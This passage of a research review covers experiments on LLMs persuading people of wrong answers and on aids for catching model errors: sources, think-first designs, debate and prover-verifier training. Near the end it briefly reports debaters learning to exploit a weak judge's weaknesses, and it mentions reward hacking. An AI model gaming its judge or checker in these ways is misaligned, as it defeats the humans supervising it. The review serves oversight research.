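A fairer test has people and models defend wrong answers to the same questions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run online with 1,242 people. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, while others took it as they chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them.

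| Persuader | Followed to the right answer | Followed to the wrong answer | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 43 points |
| Another person | 85.1% | 35.4% | 50 points |

People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with that baseline, human persuaders misled quiz takers only slightly, and Claude misled them considerably more. Claude was also better than human persuaders at steering people to right answers, but by a smaller margin.

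Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while people wrote 14. When the researchers analysed length and several features of wording together, only Claude's greater use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" had a statistically significant link to its advantage. The estimated effect of length was larger, but too uncertain to rule out chance. The researchers did not vary the extreme words experimentally, so these words may only be a sign of something else in the text.

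Claude's persuasive advantage over people began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders' effectiveness didn't change. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than people overall, but it led more quiz takers to wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). That comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment.

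### Five conversations with the same adviser

In ordinary life, people return to the same assistant many times and could learn whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments. Each participant first answered 30 deliberately misleading two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. People got about half of the questions right.

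Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers gave some participants feedback by telling them the correct answer after each conversation.

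The first three experiments used students and mostly GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind in the final conversation.

| Final question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
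| The one they were most confidently right about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| The one they were most confidently right about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The figure was higher for the wrong adviser (48% against 38%), but the difference could easily be chance.

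The figures for unsure participants overstate the model's influence. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of them would have changed their answers anyway, because they were close to guessing. In the third experiment, that estimate was only about 3%. A model that had been wrong in every conversation therefore talked nearly half of the participants who received no feedback out of a correct answer they had felt sure of.

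Learning that an adviser is usually right is useful, but this feedback also made people more likely to follow a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the adviser was reliable until its last answer, which was always wrong. Of the people who had received feedback, 67% followed that answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none.

Trust in the adviser started high and mostly fell when feedback exposed mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the adviser proved itself. Even then, people's opinion of the adviser did not fully determine whether they followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed its last piece of advice. They were also about as likely to think it had made honest mistakes as to think someone had instructed it to mislead them.

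The third experiment included a version without conversation, in which a message from "the LLM Assistant" only named an answer. These messages changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations. Much of the persuasion therefore came from the model's arguments rather than from people's willingness to defer to a machine.

### GPT-5 against another person

The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone seeking advice received feedback, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the adviser was a person. The table shows how often people ended up choosing the adviser's answer.

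| Conversations | GPT-5 | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 83% | 65% |
| Final one, adviser defending the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Final one, adviser defending the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |
| Final one, after an adviser who was always right | 90% | 51% |
| Final one, after an adviser who was right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The first row is the paper's main evidence that people trusted models more, but it includes conversations in which the participant already agreed with the adviser. The third row is more relevant here and shows that GPT-5 led people to wrong answers almost twice as often as human advisers did.

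A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped people. Jones and colleagues suggest this was because human advisers often explained even right answers badly. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to label the conversations. By its labels, people made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". People who heard an unsound justification for a right answer may have had little reason to trust the adviser next time, even after feedback confirmed the answer.

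Human advisers were also at a disadvantage because many did not believe what they were saying. The researchers assigned positions at random, so advisers had to argue against their own original answer about half of the time. On the final question, advisers defending a wrong answer succeeded in 43% of cases when they had chosen it themselves and 26% when they had not. An honestly mistaken person is therefore probably more convincing than the 33% in the table suggests, though still less convincing than GPT-5 was.

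The gap between model and person on wrong answers was 30 points in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, compared with 10 in the one by Liu and colleagues. Jones and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5 rather than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also offered no payment for correct answers and always had the final adviser disagree with the participant, which left more room to change minds. Neither team used experts as persuaders. Both told the models which side to defend, so the results show how well models can argue for wrong answers when told to. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake might argue differently.

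### When the truth had an advantage

If sound arguments are easier to defend, advisers should succeed more often when they are right. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's track record could not affect this comparison. When participants disagreed with the model, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

Almost all of this advantage came from participants who were already confident. For people who were 50% sure of their answer, the researchers estimated that the model was only about 1 point more persuasive when it was right. For people who were 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points. Confident people were much harder to mislead than less confident people when they had the right answer, but almost as easy to correct when they had the wrong one.

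This gives limited protection, because people often ask a model about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge in these experiments. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

The advantage may also come partly from the models' behaviour. In 8% of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, the models gave up and admitted it was wrong, compared with one of 1,467 conversations where they defended the right answer. Without those admissions, the overall advantage was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), although the effect of confidence remained. GPT-5 never gave up in the fourth experiment, though it defended wrong answers in many conversations.

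Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, were somewhat harder to persuade. Each standard deviation increase in this trait lowered the model's success by about 4 percentage points. This resistance applied to persuasion in general, so it does not show that these participants were better at telling right advice from wrong. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start but were no better at resisting the model.

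Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to winning the participant's agreement. Advisers who used it in their opening message were more likely to succeed, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had begun the conversation. Only an experiment that varied flattery at random could show that it caused the agreement.

### Model explanations that helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 80 university students ten difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Students saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, and the researchers picked the questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a model's explanation, a third also saw an "expert" explanation,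 and a fourth also saw the model's stated probability for each option.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and model explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

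Students given model explanations were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. They followed more of its right predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them agree with the model. They still corrected fewer than half of the wrong predictions. They accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, and the true figure could be lower because some students may have rejected the model's answer and then chosen another wrong option.

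Most of the advantage over expert explanations came from the questions the model got right. Accuracy is 0.6 times the share of right predictions followed plus 0.4 times the share of wrong ones corrected, so about 12.5 of the 17 points came from following right predictions and 4.5 from correcting wrong ones. The 4.5 points are uncertain because they reflect 38 corrections against 29, out of 80 in each group. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, probably a copying error, so its significance test for corrections is hard to rely on.

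The two kinds of explanation also differed in content as well as source. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for one or two sentences about each of the four options, so when its prediction was wrong, students could still read its comment on the right option. The researchers describe the expert help as a rationale accompanying the prediction, which suggests that students in that group saw reasons for only one option.

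The expert explanations were also less expert than the name implies. They came from an earlier study, whose researchers shortened a commercial guide's explanations of the right answers and wrote their own, in a similar style, for the wrong options, which the guide did not explain. When the prediction was wrong, the "expert" explanation was therefore a post-hoc justification by someone who knew the answer was wrong. A fairer comparison would have real experts and a model explain the same options without knowing which was right.

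These differences help reconcile the LSAT result with the persuasion experiments. ChatGPT-5 described four options for a reader, whereas GPT-5 defended one assigned answer and could respond to each objection. Cohen and colleagues also paid for each correct answer. An LSAT question contains everything a student needs to check the argument, but a student who doubts a claim about physics may have only the adviser's next message to check it against.

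The kind of task may matter too. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students worked out which shape completed a visual pattern. Written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone, and students who read them corrected only 16.2% of the model's wrong predictions. Students who saw probabilities from a different model corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). Words may be a poor way to explain shapes, but the model and the style of explanation also differed from those in the LSAT experiment, so the task may not be the cause.

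### Does it matter who readers think wrote it?

Readers may also judge an argument by its supposed author. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested this with 505 people, who each read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. All the comments came from the same collection, written by people with help from AI, but the researchers told different groups different things about who had written them.

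The table shows how logical people thought the fallacious comments were, from 1 to 5.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without fallacies received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People therefore rated them about half a point higher than comments with fallacies when they thought a human had written them, but about 1.3 points higher when they thought an AI had. Ratings without a label were close to those with an AI label, so the human label seems to have made readers less critical, rather than the AI label making them more critical. Participants who saw the two human-led labels also spent about three minutes less on the task.

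This seems to conflict with the finding that people followed GPT-5 more than human advisers. But Nahar and colleagues changed only the label on the text, whereas GPT-5 and the human advisers wrote very different arguments. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, and they still usually followed its advice. What models write may therefore persuade people despite some suspicion of AI. The tasks also differed, and people may trust a model more on physics than on opinions about the news.

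Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels hardly affected the models' ratings, but this did not always make the models better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, and the other two rated them only about 0.7 points higher. People who saw no label rated them roughly 1.4 points higher, a gap at least as large as Gemini's.

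People and models also missed different errors. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, while models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Each could therefore catch some errors that the other misses, but Nahar and colleagues did not test people and models working together.

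## Which aids help a reader reject a well-argued wrong answer?

A good aid should help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more suspicious. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called *error verifiability* to measure whether a model's own justifications do this.

A rater judges answers under two conditions, without the justification and with it. The verdicts given without it sort the answers into four cases:

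- wrong answers that the rater accepted
- wrong answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater accepted

For each of the four cases, Zhu and colleagues calculate how often the rater's verdict is correct after the justification is added. The score is the average of these four shares, with each case weighted equally regardless of how many answers it contains.

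A rater cannot raise this score just by being lenient. A rater who accepts every answer judges all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, so the four shares are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.5. A rater who accepts any fixed share *a* of the answers, regardless of whether they are right, also scores 0.5, because [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) + *a* + *a*] / 4 = 0.5.

The score also converts into discrimination, which is the average acceptance rate in the two cases with right answers (*r*) minus the average rate in the two with wrong answers (*w*). If the four cases count equally, the score equals ½ + (*r* − *w*)/2, so a rise of 0.05 in the score means a 10-percentage-point rise in discrimination.

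A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the earlier verdict also scores 0.5, because that verdict was correct in two of the four cases. So a low score can mean that the justification misled the rater or that it made no difference.

Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters for most of their tests. For comparison, they asked 19 university students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is only four judgements out of 152, so the justifications may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part, and could evidently check many of the answers themselves.

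The model raters agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model raters' results are therefore a reasonable guide to what might help people, but not a substitute for testing people.

### Mistakes that get harder to spot

Zhu and colleagues also scored two small models at successive stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimisation, a method related to RLHF that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

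The clearest change was in Tulu 3.1 8B's answers to school mathematics problems. Before preference training, the model's justifications led raters to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without a justification. This fell to 60.2% after preference training and then rose to 65.6% in the finished model. Raters became slightly better at recognising the model's right answers during preference training.

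Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made every answer more fluent and so removed clues that something was wrong. This would fit Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But Tulu also improved at the problems during this stage, from 66% correct to 82%, so its remaining mistakes were probably on harder questions, where raters would struggle too. On competition problems the same figure fell much less, from 62.6% to 60.2%, and the overall score rose.

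Raters were usually less likely to stand by their rejection of a wrong answer when the justification came from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of the school problems correctly, but raters who had rejected one of its wrong answers stood by that verdict only 26% of the time after reading its justification. For Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 78% correctly, they stood by it 76% of the time.

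The strongest models made so few mistakes on these problems that their scores are uncertain. The raters could reason before judging an answer without a justification, but had to reply at once when they saw one, so some of the changed verdicts could reflect less thinking. The pattern also has exceptions. On competition problems, for example, Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% correctly but had the highest score of the seven models tested, 0.83.

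### New wording and new information

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote justifications without changing the answers. Three of their methods changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the language more formal, or cutting repetition. Two others added information that was not in the original justification.

*Reflect-and-rephrase* compares a model's justification with several of the model's other attempts at the same question. The same model or a second one notes where the attempts disagree and rewrites the justification with the doubtful steps marked. The comparison is meant to catch mistakes that the model makes in one attempt but may not repeat in the next.

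*Oracle-rephrase* splits the justification into separate claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The rewritten justification has a visible note beside every claim that the stronger model labeled false or could not verify.

The table gives the range of changes in the error-verifiability score across three small models.

| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Academic knowledge | Common misconceptions |
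|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Oracle-rephrase | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Reflect-and-rephrase helped with mathematics and oracle-rephrase helped with factual questions, with gains of about 5 to 17 points in discrimination. Comparing attempts probably works better in mathematics because a wrong calculation tends to conflict with another attempt, whereas a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every attempt.

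The source of the gains differed between models. On competition problems, rewriting Llama 3.1 8B's justifications raised raters' rejection rate by about 11 percentage points for its wrong answers, but also by about 3 points for its right ones. With OLMo 2 7B, most of the gain came from raters accepting more right answers.

Oracle-rephrase relies on a stronger model, and anyone with access to one could ask it the original question instead. The method may still be useful for showing a reader exactly which claim is false, but it can't help people supervise the strongest model available.

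Zhu and colleagues also tried making justifications sound less certain. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and reworded the least confident share to express doubt. If low confidence were a good sign of a wrong answer, rewording only some of the answers should have worked best. In most tests, rewording all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. When right and wrong answers all express doubt, the doubt doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

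The failure of restyling may not apply to people, because in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the layout of an explanation strongly affected how many planted errors readers found.

### Links to sources

A reader who can look up a model's claims doesn't have to rely on its argument. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and reasoning questions. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked a source and corrected it.

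Asking ChatGPT further questions was much less useful. The researchers suggested prompts such as "explain why you might be wrong", but participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions. An invented model called "Theta" gave the right answer half the time, and they varied whether its reply included an explanation and three links to sources. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

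| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

Discrimination was negative without sources because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the correct ones.

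Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved discrimination between them by 16 points when there was no explanation. Explanations made people accept more of both. Adding an explanation to answers with sources raised acceptance of wrong ones by almost 9 points, which undid most of the benefit.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When they clicked, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 76% when they did not. People chose when to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent longer on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

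Most people who clicked a link still accepted the wrong answers. Links also tend to reassure readers whether or not they click, and several participants wrote that just seeing sources made a reply more credible. That reassurance could do harm in ordinary use, where a model may cite a page that does not exist or does not support its claim.

### Contradictions in plain sight

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in this experiment contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

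The contradictions were accidental and appeared with only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions help readers tell right answers from wrong ones or would make them doubt right answers just as much.

A developer can avoid removing contradictions when polishing an explanation. Reflect-and-rephrase goes further by checking separate attempts for disagreements that a reader would otherwise never see.

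### Evidence beside the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the model's answer. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a small model's verdict, its percentage certainty, and two documents they could open with a click. They could either use the verdict or say the claim needed more research.

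One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what raised or lowered the model's certainty. The third group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |

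On average, people used 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. These readers told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than Kim and colleagues' participants did, but the claims were different, and choosing "do more research" is easier than contradicting the model. Every group also had the documents, so we can't tell how people would have done without them.

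Participants did read the evidence. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Keeping the documents on the page probably helped, since following a link takes more effort. In early trials, participants were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the model, and the researchers had to change the task to draw attention back to it.

Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. This did not lead them to rely on more wrong verdicts in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and readers could compare the explanation with it. One participant wrote that reading the explanations helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic". Selective quotation would be harder to notice with longer documents.

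Evidence, like an argument, can be convincing for bad reasons. Some participants also trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed aid for scientists. Their program splits a model's answer and the papers it draws on into individual claims, then marks which of the answer's claims the papers support and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Park and colleagues found that readers notice missing steps much less often than contradictions, so it matters that the program marks omissions.

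In a test with 26 researchers, participants trusted the model less when they used the program than when they had ordinary citations, but they did not edit its text significantly more. They had limited time and found the screen cluttered, so some probably had doubts that they did not follow up. The amount of editing is only a rough measure of judgement because a correct sentence needs no changes.

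### Making readers think first

Another approach is to make people work on the question before they can rely on the model. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with pictures of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and one in four suggestions was wrong because the AI had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

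Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table compares these two approaches with working alone for choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
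| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs made people follow wrong suggestions 16 percentage points less often, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the rounded averages imply, by a rough calculation, that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell about 5 points, from about 72% to 67%. People therefore seem to have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but right suggestions were three times as common, so the smaller loss on those cancelled most of the gain.

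Even with these designs, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. They also found the think-first systems more complex. Those who trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between designs.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, made everyone answer first, then tested what else might help. About 400 people answered LSAT questions and estimated quantities in photographs, such as the number of jellybeans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers tried three alterations to the advice:

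- a standard reminder to verify the information
- coloured highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument that pointed towards the answer without stating it

The results below are for LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
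| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly lowered acceptance of all advice. Leaving the answer unstated did the same, though it reduced acceptance of bad advice more. Only the simple reminder significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad (*p* = 0.04).

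It is surprising that the reminder worked best, because it was the same for every answer and so gave no clue about which were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the argument more carefully, which can help with a self-contained LSAT question. But each percentage comes from only about 90 decisions, and the researchers made enough comparisons that one result at this level could be due to chance. In the estimation task, neither the reminder nor the other alterations significantly improved the ratio. People who see the same warning every day may also soon stop noticing it.

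Leaving the answer unstated had the clearest drawback. In the estimation task, people had to do the last calculation themselves and spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer. Many ignored the advice. By the loosest measure, the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

### Letting two models argue

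In *debate*, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. A debate worked as follows:

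1. Each debater receives one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument at the same time and can quote from the story. A program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.
3. They see each other's arguments and write again, for three rounds in total.
4. The judge reads the debate and chooses an answer.

The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Because the judge must choose between two answers, a judge with accuracy *a* accepts the right answer at rate *a* and the wrong one at rate 1 − *a*. Discrimination is therefore 2*a* − 1.

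| Help given to human judges | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 points |
| Single adviser | 78% | 56 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76 points |

Model judges were also more accurate with debate (76%) than with a single adviser (54%) or no help (48%). Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having another model select the most convincing. This made a model judge less accurate when it heard from a single adviser, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. It made the judge more accurate in debates, where both sides became more persuasive but the debater with the right answer gained more. If this holds more widely, training models to win debates would be safer than training them to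 win a judge's approval without an opponent.

Verified quotations were essential to the design because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out. The quotations may also explain why debate succeeded, while opposing experts in mock trials mostly made jurors distrust both sides. A juror who hears two experts disagree about the reliability of a test has nothing like a verified quotation to settle the matter.

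Debate also takes time. Judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements across the whole project, or at least nine minutes each.

### When debate does not help

Two earlier experiments on the same kind of reading questions found that debates of one or two turns did not help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite research which found that when the judge can read all the text the debaters have, debate does not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

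Carro and colleagues ran a test without a hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technical subjects before human judges with no expertise in those subjects. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might assume that American policy on them in the 1970s only concerned exploratory research. One debater would defend that assumption, and the other would argue that the policy restricted an existing market.

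| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but guessing could explain some or all of it. Each question had two options, so people who became completely confused and guessed would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%. Correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and guessing alone would produce 53 or more about 9% of the time. The final gap of about 9 points between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

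Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related fact that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they describe this as the benefit carrying over. But the *p*-value was 1.0, so the result gives no real support for that claim.

Combining several human judges by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion between judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. In panels of different kinds of judge, the lone judge with the wrong answer was more likely to switch.

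Debate had mixed results when weaker models were the judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Developers who want to automate supervision cannot assume a debate format that helps people will also help a model.

Some researchers have trained models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted, than ordinary training on another model's feedback. These results suggest that debate can improve training, but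 only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool.

### Critiques and explanations made for checking

A simpler aid is a written critique of what may be wrong with an answer. It can direct a reader to the step that needs checking, but it can also be wrong itself. Khan and colleagues point out that a reader who can't judge a critique may need a critique of the critique, which debate provides by letting each side reply.

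Critiques seem to help more when they target only suspect claims. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested gave reasons to doubt every answer, right or wrong. They made readers more cautious than chains of thought did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In oracle-rephrase, the checker added critical notes only to claims it had found to be false or unverifiable. Whether a claim had a note was therefore evidence about whether the answer was right, and the model raters made better judgements with the notes. Nobody has compared the two kinds of critique in one experiment with human readers, so the difference could also come from the tasks or the raters.

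Developers can also train models to write explanations that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model writes solutions and another learns to judge whether they are correct. The first model's training rewards solutions that the second can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that the clearer reasoning also helped human checkers.

A model trained this way loses some accuracy when it learns to write for a checker as well as to find the answer, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". In 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed a version of the game intended to reduce this loss. The method's advantage over rewriting is that it can shape the solution from the start. But a model that learns to satisfy a weak checker could also learn what the checker overlooks, as the debaters trained by Wells and colleagues did.

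### Comparing the aids

The experiments used different questions, readers and error rates, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable.

| Aid | What it adds | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | A clearer layout or wording | Made model raters worse on school maths; mixed results elsewhere | One rewrite |
| Confidence wording | Expressions of doubt | Almost no change for model raters | One rewrite |
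| Reflect-and-rephrase | Disagreements between several attempts | Discrimination up about 5 to 17 points on maths, with model raters; unreliable on facts | Several extra answers to each question |
| Oracle-rephrase | A stronger model's verdict on each claim | Discrimination up about 5 to 17 points on factual questions, with model raters | Access to a stronger model |
| Links to sources | Outside information, for those who read it | Discrimination up 16 points without an explanation and 8 with one | About 10 to 30 seconds more per question without an explanation |
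| Visible contradictions | A sign that the explanation is unsound | Wrong-answer acceptance of 70%, compared with 83%; effect on right answers unknown | Less polished text |
| Evidence on the same page | Documents to compare with the verdict | People used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones; no comparison without evidence | Reading two documents for each claim |
| Claim-by-claim map of the papers | Unsupported and missing claims | Lower trust, but no significant change in editing | A cluttered screen |
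| Think-first designs | A chance to form one's own view | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%; no gain in overall accuracy | A delay or extra step, and some good advice lost |
| Reminder to verify | A prompt to check | Discrimination up 17 points on LSAT questions; no significant gain on estimates | Very little, though it may wear off |
| Highlighting uncertain words | The model's own word probabilities | Mostly lowered acceptance of all advice | More reading time and less good advice followed |
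| Debate with verified quotations | An opposing case and checked evidence | Accuracy of 88%, compared with 78% for a single adviser | At least nine minutes per judgement |
| Debate without a hidden text | An opposing case | Accuracy up from 41% to 58%, but not clearly better than guessing | Reading three rounds of argument |
| Prover-verifier training | Solutions written for a checker | Clearer reasoning for human checkers | Extra training and some loss of accuracy |

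## Can automated tests detect a justification made up after the answer?

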